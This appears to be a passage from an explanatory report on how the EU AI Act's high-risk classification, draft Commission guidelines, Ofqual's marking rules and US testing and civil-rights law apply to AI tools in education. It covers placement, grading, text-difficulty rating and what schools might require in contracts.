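None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for education on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

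The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of the four uses. The guidelines aren't binding, though Jones Day expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark.

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Placement test that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
| Program that proposes marks counting towards a final grade | High-risk |
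| Learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades | High-risk |
| Program that adjusts the difficulty of course materials to a student's performance | Not high-risk |
| Reading-skills tool that gives feedback only to students | Not high-risk |
| Program that checks a teacher's exam for unclear wording without changing its difficulty | Exempt |

The European Commission includes placement tools on the list even though teachers can override their recommendations, because the tools could still misclassify students and harm their long-term prospects.

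The exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past decisions, and preparatory tasks. Under the article reproduced in the European Union's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider who relies on an exemption must document the assessment and register the system. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. The Commission notes that AI systems used in education often do this.

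Rating a text without rating a student, such as labelling the ecosystem passage grade 5, seems to fall outside the high-risk list, because all four uses involve judgements about people. If the same rating is part of a program that tests students and recommends their class, the whole program is high-risk. A practice app that only adjusts its questions isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the school uses the app's estimate of a student's level to decide grades or classes. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, warns in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that anyone who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties of its provider. A school that used a general chatbot to place students might therefore have more duties than it expects.

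Adjusting difficulty is sometimes hard to distinguish from choosing a level. The draft excludes programs that adapt course materials but includes those that determine the most suitable "course, programme, or training module" for a student to take next. An app that moves a struggling student to an easier module arguably does both. The draft also doesn't specify whether a reading group within a class counts as a level of education.

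### British and US rules

Ofqual's rules are stricter than the EU's in that they don't allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual has told exam boards this since September 2023. The rules require human judgement, and Ofqual (2024) also cites possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It updated its policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", as quoted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Ofqual (2026) considers AI promising for checking and training human markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

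The ban applies to regulated qualifications in England, not to a teacher who uses AI to mark homework or an app that chooses a passage. It covers only the marking of answers, so it doesn't prevent an exam board from using a language model to estimate how hard a new question is.

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU Act. The Every Student Succeeds Act requires state tests to be valid and reliable for their purposes and consistent with professional testing standards. Civil rights laws also forbid schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, national origin or disability, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Within these limits, states differ in how much essay scoring they leave to machines. Massachusetts has people score a tenth of the essays in the lower grades. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90% of the essays on the main state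 tests last year, according to a state spokesperson cited in the newsletter ClassCloud.

These testing rules don't require a company to show that a passage it labels grade 5 suits fifth-graders. A school that wants such evidence will usually have to ask for it before buying. The contract could require the company to report errors by grade and subject, name the model it uses and announce any change of model early enough for a new test.
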